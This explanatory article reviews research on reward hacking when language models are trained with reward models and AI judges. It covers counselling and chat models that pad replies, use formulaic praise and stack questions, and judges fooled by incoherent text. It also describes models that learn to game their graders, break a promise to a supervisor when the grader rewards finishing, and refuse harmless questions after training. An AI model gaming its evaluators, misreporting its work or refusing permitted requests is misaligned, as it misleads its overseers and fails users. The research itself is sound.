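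With judges that reasoned in writing before grading, the large model's grades kept rising too. The researchers read the replies and found that the policy had learned a formula that avoided the user's request altogether and still earned high grades, even from the model that served as the gold standard. One 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. So a gold score that never falls is reassuring only if the gold evaluator doesn't share the proxy's flaws.

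Testing the judges beforehand would have given little warning. On a fixed set of replies, judges that reasoned agreed with the large model only slightly more than judges that did not, yet the policies trained with the two kinds of judge behaved very differently.

Sometimes quality hardly improves even early in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge improved accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points. The table shows three of the pairings, all with the smaller policy.

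| Judge's size | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 3 billion (Qwen) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion (Qwen) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judges had accepted some wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted an answer from the larger policy that was right at every step until the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge had been limiting that policy. The smaller policy made no clear progress under either reward. Larger judges were harder to exploit than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size varied widely across families.

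### Drifting into a flaw and modelling the grader

A model can learn to exploit its evaluator without representing that it has one, because the update rule alone can reinforce a flaw that happened to score well until the model produces it regularly. A coding model, for instance, may learn to mark difficult tests to be skipped without representing how its work is scored.

A policy might instead model its grader and write whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking policy behaves well wherever its grader rewards good behaviour, so it doesn't necessarily exploit the grader. A policy can also exploit its grader without reward-seeking, as when it skips tests out of habit.

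A habit and a strategy can produce identical replies, so researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbook passages. In one copy's texts, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while company leaders want honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

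The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A model that followed the company's leaders would have broken the promise more often when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

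Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to strengthen the tendency, because tracking the grader works in many different training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait like this more common. The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL.

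The o3 tests covered coding and honesty, not emotional support. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. Drift is therefore the simpler explanation when a counselling model's replies become formulaic. If drift is the cause, correcting the evaluator's flaw and training the model further should weaken the habit. A reward-seeking model would also change its replies, but only to suit the corrected evaluator, and it might write differently when it did not expect to be graded.

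### Why empathy is exposed

In maths, Wang could replace the judge with the correct answers and see what the judge's scores had obscured. There is no answer key for replies to the exhausted user. Even a developer who found out whether the user slept better would learn only about the effect of the reply the user received. RL requires scores for all the replies in the group, including the 15 out of 16 that nobody sends.

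The developer therefore falls back on an evaluator that reads the text, and caring text has many surface features that are easy to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the good replies in a preference dataset name the person's feeling, and 30% of the bad ones do. In a pair with one good and one bad reply, only the good one names the feeling 49% of the time, and only the bad one does 9% of the time. A reward model that checked only for this feature, and guessed when the replies were alike, would pick the good reply in 70% of pairs, compared with 78% for Sword Health's actual reward model.

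A policy can name a feeling in every reply far more easily than it can work out what would help. Once every reply names a feeling, doing so no longer distinguishes good replies from bad ones, and a rule that favors it is right only half the time. The developer won't notice this by testing the reward model on the original data, because its accuracy there is still 70%. Miao and colleagues trace the problem to the labels, which a reward model can fit with more than one rule.

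Testing the policy on new conversations with the same reward model won't reveal the problem either. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy has learned to earn high scores even on conversations it has never seen.

Data labelers can add to the problem by valuing warmth over accuracy. Lambert warns that preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive can reinforce agreement with whatever the user says. He cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After the update, the model told a user who felt like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

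## What preference reward models teach a model that comforts people

Zhang and colleagues trained two evaluators of empathy for their chat companion, both on the same preference data. One was a conventional reward model, fine-tuned from WorldPM-72B, an existing 72-billion-parameter preference model. The other was a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons in writing about the user's personality and present needs, then decides which of two replies suits that user better.

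They tested both on pairs labelled by the same annotators as the training data and on unfamiliar pairs whose replies came from another company's model, Kimi-K2. WorldPM did better on both sets.

| Evaluator | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | What happened in RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy judge, 32B | 93.3% | 69.0% | Reward rose steadily, without a sudden jump |

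The test was stricter for the judge, which got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the replies in both orders. Even so, a developer with only these accuracy figures would have picked WorldPM.

With WorldPM as the reward model, the policy's replies grew within a few steps to the maximum length the training setup allowed, regardless of what they contained. This happened with two RL algorithms. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are. Entropy rose together with reward and length, then fell as the reward neared its maximum. They conclude that the policy was heading for the length exploit from the start, first exploring and then settling on longer replies because those earned more reward.

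### Why 98% accuracy gave no warning

Zhang and colleagues attribute WorldPM's bias toward long answers to its training data. They had kept only high-scoring answers as the preferred answer in each pair, and these were typically longer than the rejected ones. When they checked by hand, the longer answers were often better. WorldPM had therefore learned a real pattern in its data, but it gave length far too much weight.

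The way the pairs were built probably made this easier. The preferred replies came from a pipeline in which a language model rewrote weak drafts until they were excellent, while the rejected replies were drafts that had received low grades. A reward model could therefore identify the preferred reply by anything that rewriting tended to add, such as length or polish. An accuracy of 98% is also suspiciously high for a test of empathy, since even trained psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate it.

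A bias can go unnoticed when a reward model is tested on how it ranks replies, and can even improve the result. Suppose a reward model scores each reply as its true quality plus one point for every 50 words. In the test set, a good reply with a quality of 3 and a length of 150 words scores 6, while a poor one with a quality of 1 and a length of 50 words scores 2. The reward model ranks them correctly, and by a wider margin than quality alone would give. During RL, the policy then writes a 2,000-word reply with a quality of 0, which scores 40. The test set contained no such reply, so the test could not show how the reward model would score one.

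Miao and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data, a standard one and one designed to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. With Mistral-7B, the standard one was very slightly more accurate on held-out pairs from the training datasets (73.7% against 73.6% on helpfulness, and 73.6% against 73.4% on harmlessness). They then trained a policy on each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the replies. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained on the standard reward model won 9% of the comparisons, lost 76%, and tied the rest. The second reward model was more accurate on less familiar benchmarks, but by a few points at most, which hardly suggests such a large difference between the policies.

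Benchmark accuracy is still useful for weeding out bad reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on a benchmark, then used some of them in RL, and found that low scores roughly predicted poor results. Reward models that scored between about 50 and 68, however, produced similarly good policies. But when the reward model had a different base model from the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

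Another option is to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own replies, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports separately from accuracy on a fixed dataset. The test replies would then be more like the ones the reward model scores during RL. But before RL, a policy rarely writes worthless 2,000-word replies, so a test on its early output could also miss a length bias.

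It is less clear that the judge was the safer evaluator, because Zhang and colleagues added their humanlikeness reward to the run with the judge but not to the WorldPM run. That reward may have blocked the length exploit by itself, since a reply that fills the maximum length looks nothing like a person's chat message. The judge also compared each reply with a reference answer and returned only a win or a loss, and either change delayed the exploit when applied to WorldPM. The experiment shows that an accurate reward model can fail badly, but not how much of the judge's better result came from its written reasoning.

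### Two hundred steps on one reward model

A developer can easily spot a reply that runs to the maximum length, but might overlook the problem in Sword Health's training run, where each reply looks reasonable on its own.

Baldo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released model that had already been through RL or similar training, for clinical appropriateness. The only reward in this run was the score from their reward model, which was trained on about 30,000 preference samples. That score kept rising over 200 steps, while the MindEval grade fell from its peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the last step.

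Scores fell most on the axis for natural language free of repeated phrases and templates. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. That opening is fine in a single reply, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that the policy has used it with hundreds of other people.

Other changes affected what the replies did for the patient. In one conversation, the counsellor asks whether the patient managed to pause when they noticed their irritation building, or whether it took over. The patient answers, "Kinda took over". The trained model replies with about 200 words. It recounts the patient's week, congratulates them on what they noticed, mentions a family brunch that morning, offers three techniques and asks two questions. A version trained with penalties for such habits asks what it looked like when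 the irritation took over.

In another conversation, the person says that their wife made them smile that day because they met her after her dental appointment and had ice cream. The trained model replies, "I love how you framed it", and asks what she was like on that first date, mistaking the afternoon for the day the couple first met. Then it asks whether the person would rather talk about their family or something else. The reply's warmth may have earned it a good score despite the mistake, but Baldo and colleagues do not give scores for individual examples.

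To measure how common these habits were, the researchers used a list of 20 that another language model had compiled while monitoring the training run with penalties. A judge found at least one of the habits in over 90% of replies from the model trained on the reward alone. The average reply had more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start of training.

These figures depend partly on what the researchers asked for. They gave the model that compiled the list examples of typical exploits, including padding, stacked questions and formulaic openings, which helps explain why the list is full of them. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the list includes phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark" before an observation, which many counsellors would consider good manners. The falling grades are evidence that the habits as a group did harm, or at least accompanied it,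 but nobody has measured the effect of each habit separately.

### Stories that all became "galactic"

The same thing happened in a second run with a different task and reward model, so the problem was not limited to Sword Health's data. The policy wrote short stories in response to 12,414 prompts, and a reward model released by other researchers, which was trained on people's preferences between stories, scored them. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, the policy's score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8.

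By then, almost every story the model wrote contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues tested it on 971 held-out prompts, and it returned to one theme regardless of the prompt. Habits from a parallel run with penalties suggest how a story might reach that theme. Plots escalated until the fate of the planet or the cosmos depended on an ordinary character's fate. In one story, a sheep prevented the destruction of a continent. Other stories had several epilogues after the plot had ended, or had an opponent abandon their beliefs after one short speech.

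Higher stakes probably make many stories more gripping, and readers comparing two stories about a lost dog may well prefer the one in which more depends on finding it. But a comparison between two stories gives the reward model no information about how tiresome high stakes would be by the hundredth story.

The habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, although the reward model scores only the story. The share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues point out that the policy generates each story with its reasoning in context, so patterns rewarded in the story can transfer to the reasoning. The training update also usually rewards every word the policy generated, including the reasoning. They warn that this could make reasoning less useful to researchers who read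 it to find out what a model is doing.

### Training on whole conversations

So far the policy had written only one reply to each existing conversation. Training it on several turns might seem to remove the problem, because the reward model's input would then include the policy's earlier replies. If three of them had begun with "Okay", the reward model might score a fourth "Okay" reply lower.

Baldo and colleagues tried this with the counselling model. Each rollout began with a conversation from their dataset. The policy then took turns with a simulated patient, writing up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far. The mean of those scores was the reward for the whole rollout, so every reply in it received the same advantage.

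MindEval grades again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. When the researchers repeated the multi-turn run with penalties, the list of exploits again included stacked questions and questions with ready-made options. It also included faults that are easier to see in a conversation, such as replies that did not follow from the patient's last message and a routine closing question asking whether there was anything else to discuss.

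There are at least two likely reasons the extra turns did not help. The reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences between replies, and if few of those preferences depended on repetition across a conversation, it would have learned little about penalising repetition. The reward was also a mean, so a trick that raised the score of one reply could raise the average further when the policy used it in all four.

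### What the exploited cues once indicated

Most of these habits exaggerate something a good counsellor does, which is why a reward model learns to favor them and why banning the underlying behaviour would be a poor solution.

Length used to be a sign of effort and completeness. A counsellor who writes three sentences to the exhausted user has usually thought about the problem more than one who writes "Sorry to hear that!" More than half of the 20 habits on the counselling list add length, so a developer who caps the length of replies removes some of the reward for those habits. But a cap does not make the remaining sentences more useful. Five of the 20 habits involve unrequested explanations of why a technique works or how a symptom affects other parts of life. Such explanations show knowledge and can persuade a sceptical patient to try an exercise, but they burden someone who has already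 agreed to try it or who was talking about something else.

*Stock validation* imitates acceptance. When a counsellor picks out something difficult a person has done and says why it mattered, the person learns that somebody noticed. Stock validation gives the praise without the reason. In the multi-turn run, the model called people's ideas "clever" or "perfect" when the people had only agreed to something minor. In another version, the model tells people what they have realised before they have said so.

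Restatement works similarly. Therapists repeat part of what a client has said to check that they understood, and the client can correct them. A policy can produce the same words by copying from the conversation. The counselling list flags replies that restate for three or more sentences before asking a question. The ornate reply to the exhausted user only restates what the user said.

*Stacked questions*, several asked in one reply, exaggerate curiosity. A good question shows that the counsellor has followed the story and leaves the next step to the client. If one question raises the reward model's score, a second may raise it again, even though the client, unlike the reward model, has to answer both. Some replies also supply the possible answers, as in "is it more that X, or is it that Y?" This can help someone struggling to find words, but it also limits the conversation to the two explanations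 the model offered.

These exploits also occur with reward models that were not trained on psychologists' choices. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small judge model to reward policies for continuing a human conversation. The policies also learned to write overlong replies, reaffirm details for no reason and ask unnecessary clarifying questions. Some put several alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses, so that one reply contained more than one attempt. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, which led to new exploits. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers had not used in training because of its cost.

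*Emotion-word stuffing* exploits a sign of perceptiveness. Someone who can tell that a friend is ashamed, and not just sad, has understood more about them. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip. The main reward was a formula that compared the list with human labels, and the model learned to produce long lists full of near-synonyms.

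The formula made this almost free. It first merges synonyms and related emotions into groups with the help of emotion wheels, which are diagrams that place specific feelings under broader ones. Then it removes duplicates and computes two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's groups that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct groups that the model found. The score is their harmonic mean:

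F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct labels are "sad" and "tired", and that they belong to different groups. A model that answers "sad" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. If it answers "sad, sorrowful, gloomy, weary", the first three words merge into one group and "weary" matches "tired", so it scores 1. The answer "sad, weary" would also score 1, so the formula doesn't penalize the two redundant words. A model that is unsure can keep adding words to raise its chance of a match, and only words that fall into a wrong group lower its score.

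Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the score by a penalty for long lists. When an answer has more words than there are correct labels, one version of the penalty divides the number of correct labels by the number of words. In the example, this halves the score of the four-word answer and leaves "sad, weary" at 1. All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though the strictest also made the reward deteriorate. The model's test score was 68.4 without a penalty and 68.1 with the mildest one, so the extra words had added only about 0.3 points, even when measured by the formula itself.

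This model recognises emotions but doesn't comfort anyone, and its reward was a fixed formula with a known loophole. A preference reward model could have a similar loophole if its training pairs rarely included replies that named too many feelings.

*Excess caution* comes from a quality that matters a great deal in emotional support. A model should decline some requests, and it should direct a person in danger to a crisis line. Miao and colleagues trained their reward models on a mixture of helpful and harmless behaviour, and took about half of the RL prompts from the harmlessness data. In one of their published examples, a user who was thinking of getting a chinchilla asked for information. Before RL, the model described the animal's habits and diet, though repetitively. After training on the standard reward model, it refused on ethical grounds and repeatedly told the user to "reach out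 for help and support".

The model similarly refused to answer a question about how to put out food for wild deer, and offered advice for anyone struggling with substance use. It then repeated the phrase about help and support until it filled most of the reply. But when a user asked how to comfort a friend whose dog had died, the model sensibly advised listening, helping with practical tasks, and not rushing the friend's grief. A developer who tested it only on questions about sadness could have missed the problem. Miao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the failure, so the examples do not show how often it occurred. When the researchers added a KL penalty to the same training, the model answered the questions about chinchillas and deer normally.

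## How judges of humanlikeness are deceived

Zhang and colleagues also wanted their chat companion to sound like a person. At first they asked leading general-purpose models whether each reply came from a human or a machine, and used the verdict as a reward. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One reply, in translation, opens with the question "Secular morality?" twice. It then praises the reader as free, loved, brave and fearless, dismisses morality as a shackle, and trails off into "you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified this passage as human, with a confidence of 95 out of 100.

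### Incoherence mistaken for emotion

The prompt should have led Gemini to judge the text machine-written, because it listed disjointed sentences, exaggerated emotion and meaningless filler as signs of a machine and described human writing as coherent and fluent. In its explanation, Gemini mentioned the repetition and the fragments, but described the repetition as a way of building intensity and the fragments at the end as the words of someone whose feelings were too strong to express. Gemini wrote that machines' emotional text is too neat, so the loss of control showed that the author was human.

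The premise is reasonable for ordinary chatbot output, which tends to be neat, but not for a policy rewarded for passing as human, because any model can write messily. Under this argument, very little could count as evidence of a machine once a text is emotional enough. Gemini also gave its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation may not describe how it reached that verdict.

Zhang and colleagues collected outputs like this one as *hard negatives*, bad replies that had already fooled a judge. They tested several judges on these and on an ordinary test set.

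| Judge | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained judge, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The low scores on the hard negatives partly reflect how the researchers chose them, since these replies had fooled judges of the same kind. The set also seems small, because the percentages fit a total of 96 examples. The results on the ordinary test set are more worrying, because none of the leading models clearly beat guessing, which would be right about half the time if the set were balanced between the two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers optimise these models to be helpful and harmless, and recognising how people talk is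 a different skill.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy and people 73%. Several of the AI judges called most dialogues human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports 47% accuracy for AI examiners and 72% for people in text chats. Newer models do better, at least when they can compare two conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human conversation out of a pair 78% of the time.

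### The judge that failed the test and trained better

One of the two trained judges at the bottom of the table is given only the reply, and the other is also given the conversation before it. To train the second judge to use that conversation, Zhang and colleagues took dialogues between people and replaced the last reply with a machine's. They also swapped the final user messages of two dialogues, so that a natural reply no longer answered what came before it.

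The judge that was more accurate on the hard negatives worked worse in reinforcement learning. The judge without context was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the judge with context, so a developer would naturally choose it. But the policy trained with it learned to write natural-sounding lines that made no logical sense in the conversation. The judge with context balanced naturalness and coherence better, and the researchers call it the only viable option of the two.

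Suppose the exhausted user describes the nights at the hospital and the policy answers, "haha same, just got home, starving". A judge that reads only this line should call it human, since plenty of people have typed something like it. The reply is wrong only in the context of the conversation, so no collection of isolated lines could have revealed the fault. The hard negatives recorded how an earlier policy had fooled earlier judges, so a judge can pass that test and still have a new flaw.

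The judge with context held up even though it accepted more than two-thirds of the hard negatives, which is harder to explain. A flaw in a judge does harm only if the policy writes text that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates a judge's exposure by combining how often the policy produces a flawed answer with how often the judge accepts it. A fine-tuned chat model probably doesn't write "you, you, you" very often. Under the earlier judges, the model may have reached that output gradually, earning a reward for each step away from the conversation, and the judge with context may not have rewarded the first of those steps.

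Missing context is another possible explanation. Gemini received the "Secular morality?" passage without any surrounding conversation. If the judge with context also received the hard negatives that way, the test left out the information this judge had learned to use.

Zhang and colleagues describe the difference between the two RL runs only in words. The stable run also included a reward for empathy, so the judge may not be the only reason it was stable. On the humanlikeness part of CharacterEval, a public benchmark, supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score from 2.85 to 3.08 and RL then raised it to 3.12, so most of the measured gain came from imitating existing conversations. The 31.3% is also still a concern, because a longer run or a different policy might find the flaws that this one missed.

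### A judge that knows the real reply

A developer who has real conversations can show the judge what the person actually said next. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* describes a Stanford experiment that did this. The researchers split everyday dialogues into about 76,000 training examples, each with a conversation so far and the line that a human author wrote next. The policy wrote 16 candidates for that line. The judge, a copy of the 3-billion-parameter model that the policy started from, gave each candidate up to one point for matching the meaning of the real line and up to one for including all its information.

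The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the policy reasoned in writing before it replied. To check this result, the researchers measured the log-probability that each trained model gave to real replies it had not seen, where a number closer to zero is better. They also asked two annotators to choose between the model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations, without telling them which was which.

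The third column below shows each log-probability as a typical probability per token (a piece of text), assuming the log-probabilities are natural logarithms averaged over tokens.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Typical probability per token | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |
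| Likelihood of real replies | −1.72 | 18% | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 29% | 49.75% |

The annotators never preferred a reply from either judge-trained model. Those replies were long and ingratiating, and some repeated recent lines of the conversation word for word. Reasoning made the problem worse, apparently because it helped the policy find replies the judge would accept. A falling log-probability would not prove much without the annotators' verdict, because RL concentrates a policy on a few kinds of reply and makes all others less probable, even if the favoured ones are good.

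This failure comes partly from the choice of goal, since neither criterion measured whether the reply sounded human. The researchers had also considered scoring style and intention. But even after a lot of work on the prompts, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.35 for style and 0.34 for intention on 50 samples. The correlations for meaning and completeness were above 0.5, so the researchers kept those two. That is a sensible way to choose criteria, but it left style out of the reward. Rewarding completeness also encourages longer replies, because a reply that mentions everything will probably include whatever the person said.

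### Training on what people wrote

The more successful models in the table had no judge. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the real replies directly. The version with reasoning first lets the policy write a thought z about the conversation x, and scores the thought by the log-probability that the policy then gives to the real reply y. The training objective is the average of this score over possible thoughts, which can never exceed the quantity that the researchers want to raise:

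average over z of log p(y | x, z) ≤ log p(y | x)

Suppose the policy is equally likely to have either of two thoughts. The real reply has a probability of 0.2 after one and 0.02 after the other. Its overall probability is the average, 0.11, which has a logarithm of −2.21. The average of the two logarithms is lower, at −2.76. Training raises this lower figure by making the useful thought more common and by making the real reply more probable after each thought.

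This method scores the policy on the probability it assigns to a real person's reply, never on replies it generates itself. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so shifting probability towards padding or flattery leaves less for the person's reply and lowers the score. This blocks the exploits that the judge had rewarded, but it requires a supply of real replies from the kind of person the developer wants to imitate.

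The evidence that reasoning helped is thin, since the win rates of 47.25% and 49.75% differ by only five judgements out of 200. Training on likelihood also leads a policy to do what people do, whether or not it is kind. In one test conversation, someone whose cat has run away still hopes she will return. The model trained with reasoning answered, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." The researchers consider this empathetic. It sounds human, but someone who has just lost a cat may not want to hear about another person's.

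### A larger judge and a capped reward

Wang and colleagues, who built the user simulator at MIT and Stanford, came to a much more favourable view of judges. Their judge, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, has about 50 times as many as the policy. It reads the user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages in random order. One is real and the other comes from the policy. The judge's answer becomes a score from 1, when it is certain that the real message is the human one, to 7, when it is certain that the policy's message is. A score of 4 means that it cannot tell. The reward is:

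reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 was added because in early experiments the judge rated the policy's messages as substantially more human than real ones. A perfect imitation should score 4 on average, because the judge would have no basis for choosing. A score of 7 means the judge confidently mistook a real person for a machine.

Suppose four candidate messages score 3, 5, 6 and 7. Without the cap, their rewards would be 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, with a mean of 0.71. Training would make the message that scored 5 less likely, because its reward is below the mean, and would reinforce the one that scored 7 the most. With the cap, the last three all get 0.67 against a mean of 0.58, so the policy gains no reward by raising a message's score from 5 to 7.

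The judge follows a long prompt to assess whether a message reacts to the right point, whether its aim suits this user, and whether its style and length fit the user's habits. It subtracts points for copying from the user's history, speaking in the wrong role, attacking a claim that nobody made, and sounding like an assistant. These penalties may well be responses to exploits in earlier runs. A separate formula penalises messages whose length differs too much from that of the real message. In chat, a message loses nothing if it is between 60% and 140% as long as the real one. A message ten times as long loses 0.40, more than half of the highest possible reward.

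Even this judge relies a good deal on surface features. In one published example, a user who types in lower case asked where rain comes from. The user's real next message was "is it safe to drink the rain", and the policy wrote, "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the policy's question full marks for relevance but only 0.3 out of 1 for style, because of its standard capitalisation and punctuation. It correctly preferred the real message, but the policy could have scored higher with the same predictable question by dropping the capital letter and the question mark.

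### What a win rate above one half means

Wang and colleagues also recruited 360 people to take the judge's place. Each participant read a user's earlier messages and then chose which of two replies that user had written. The table gives the share of choices in which participants picked the model's reply, with 600 choices behind each figure. For the similarity reward in the second row, a judge compares the content of the model's reply with that of the real one.

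| Model | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | .49 | .41 |
| Fine-tuning, then similarity reward | .50 | .52 |
| Fine-tuning, then capped humanlikeness reward | .57 | .50 |

On chat, the capped reward did significantly better than either alternative, with a 95% confidence interval of .52 to .62. On Reddit, it beat fine-tuning alone but not the similarity reward.

If people could not tell the model from the user, the win rate would be .50. At .57, they detected some difference but mistook the model for the human more often than not. Taken literally, the win rates imply that the model with the similarity reward imitated users more closely on chat, at least on average. The other model's messages fitted people's idea of a human better than the real messages did.

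An innocent explanation for a win rate above 50% is that real users sometimes write odd things, so a model that always writes something typical can win by avoiding oddness. Suppose one real message in five is so odd that human judges reject it 85% of the time, and that they guess on the rest. The model's win rate would be 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.57. Avoiding oddness would hardly matter in a chat companion, but it would matter in a simulated user, because an assistant that trains with one needs practice with odd messages.

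The policy may instead have learned cues that mislead both people and model judges. The reward slightly encourages this, since it is 0.67 for a score of 5 and 0.5 for a score of 4. Capping the score at 4 would have removed any gain from seeming more human than the user.

Win rates also depend on how good the human judges are. In a Finnish version of the Turing test, participants' final guesses about whether they were talking to a machine were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports the test, points out that such a result doesn't show whether the machine imitated people well or the participants judged poorly. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally identified the real user more accurately than their participants did, except for the model with the capped reward on chat, where the two did about equally well.

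### Which cues earn the points

A more transparent score would let a developer see such cues before training. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) builds one from the transcripts of 557 games in which a person talked to a human and a machine and guessed which was which. The players guessed right only 55% of the time, while GPT-5 was right 65% of the time when it compared the same pairs of conversations.

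The researchers condensed GPT-5's stated reasons into a list of traits. GPT-5 then rated single conversations from 1 to 5 on each trait, and a logistic regression assigned the weights. With the 16 most influential traits, the score is:

score = weight 1 × rating 1 + … + weight 16 × rating 16 − 2.66

A positive score means "human". This method classified 77% of the conversations correctly, so the same model did better when it rated specific traits than when it just picked the human. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rating traits, because the traits came from the same transcripts. On a separate set of medical conversations, human patients scored well above simulated ones, but the simulated patients ran on the much older GPT-3.5.

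Brief and casual replies get the largest weight, 1.37. Typing errors and loose punctuation get 0.71, and lower-case texting gets 0.47. Some traits that GPT-5 had associated with humans got negative weights, including natural, idiomatic phrasing (−0.73) and natural follow-up questions (−0.43). This can happen in a regression when traits overlap, and it is harmless as long as the score only classifies finished conversations. Using the score as a reward, however, rewards the policy for changing each trait separately. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating for typing errors adds 2.8 points, while the same change for follow-up questions subtracts 1.7. A reply to the exhausted user would therefore score higher with bad spelling than with a question about the nights.

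Hasan and colleagues used this score to rank conversations that eight existing models had generated, including one of the models they later trained. They then trained on the ranked pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, instead of running RL on the score. Because the conversations were fixed in advance, the policy had less opportunity to exploit loopholes in the score. In the 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers examined closely, brevity and casualness changed most. Its ratings also became more uniform on several traits, including follow-up questions and staying on topic, which may be an early sign that its replies were becoming formulaic.

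They then asked 69 people to play a doctor and talk to two simulated patients at a time. The trained model had a win rate of 62%, compared with 54% for the same model before training and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Training made the model seem more human than the models it was compared with, but because every patient was a machine, the test can't show whether it would pass for a person. When 55 participants explained how they had chosen, 22 mentioned brevity and 18 mentioned typical signs of AI text, such as long dashes. People evidently use many of the cues in the score, so a policy that learns to produce them may fool both its judge and its human testers.

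### Why the two experiments disagree

The judge's reward ruined the Stanford model but improved the one from Wang and colleagues, who also report that training on this reward beat training on likelihood. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because they did not test the full likelihood method, which had reached a win rate of 49.75% at Stanford. Their version rewarded only the thoughts and omitted the part that trains the reply itself, because training was more stable without it. They also left this version out of the human test because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given it low scores.

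The most obvious difference between the two judges is size, which may help explain why only one caused a collapse. The Stanford policy was judged by a model no more capable than itself, and its tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger judges have also been harder to exploit in other tasks. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues saw leading models accept nonsense.

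The comparison with a real message also does not seem essential. The similarity reward in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, much like the reward at Stanford, did not depend on identifying which of two messages was human, and it produced no collapse. Its prompt did penalize padding by subtracting points for content that the real reply lacked. Hasan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when it rated conversations one at a time, though it used specific traits to rate them.

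The length penalty probably helped, but the Stanford researchers also tried rewarding length, and new exploits appeared. The cap addresses a different problem, a policy that seems more human than people do, and would have done little for a model that lost every comparison. In their ablations, Wang and colleagues varied the information about the user but not the cap, the length penalty or the size of the judge, so how much each of those three contributed is unknown.

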